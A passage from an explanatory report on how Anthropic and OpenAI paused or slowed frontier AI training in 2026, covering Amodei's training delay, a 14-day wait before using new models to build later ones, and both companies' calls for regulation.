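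Amodei said no safety incident prompted the training delay. That makes the delay the closest of these cases to preventive action, since Anthropic was responding to abilities it expected later models to have. It used the time to move engineers to safety and security work, and had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

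Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it would use a new frontier model to help build later ones. This would slow the growth in capability a little, while Goldstein's proposed cap would limit it more firmly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the company, acting alone, adopted less than a quarter of that. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

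In the November essay, Amodei called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic and several other companies had already signed a voluntary agreement with Trump to police themselves, but Amodei thought only a law could make everyone comply. He wanted companies to assess the risks before each new training run as well as before release, and regulators to be able to block a model that was too dangerous.

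Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had also asked California to require monitoring of advanced models during training, according to its *Pacing our model development*. By early December both companies were asking for limits on their competitors as well as themselves, but each had still designed, timed and ended its pauses on its own.
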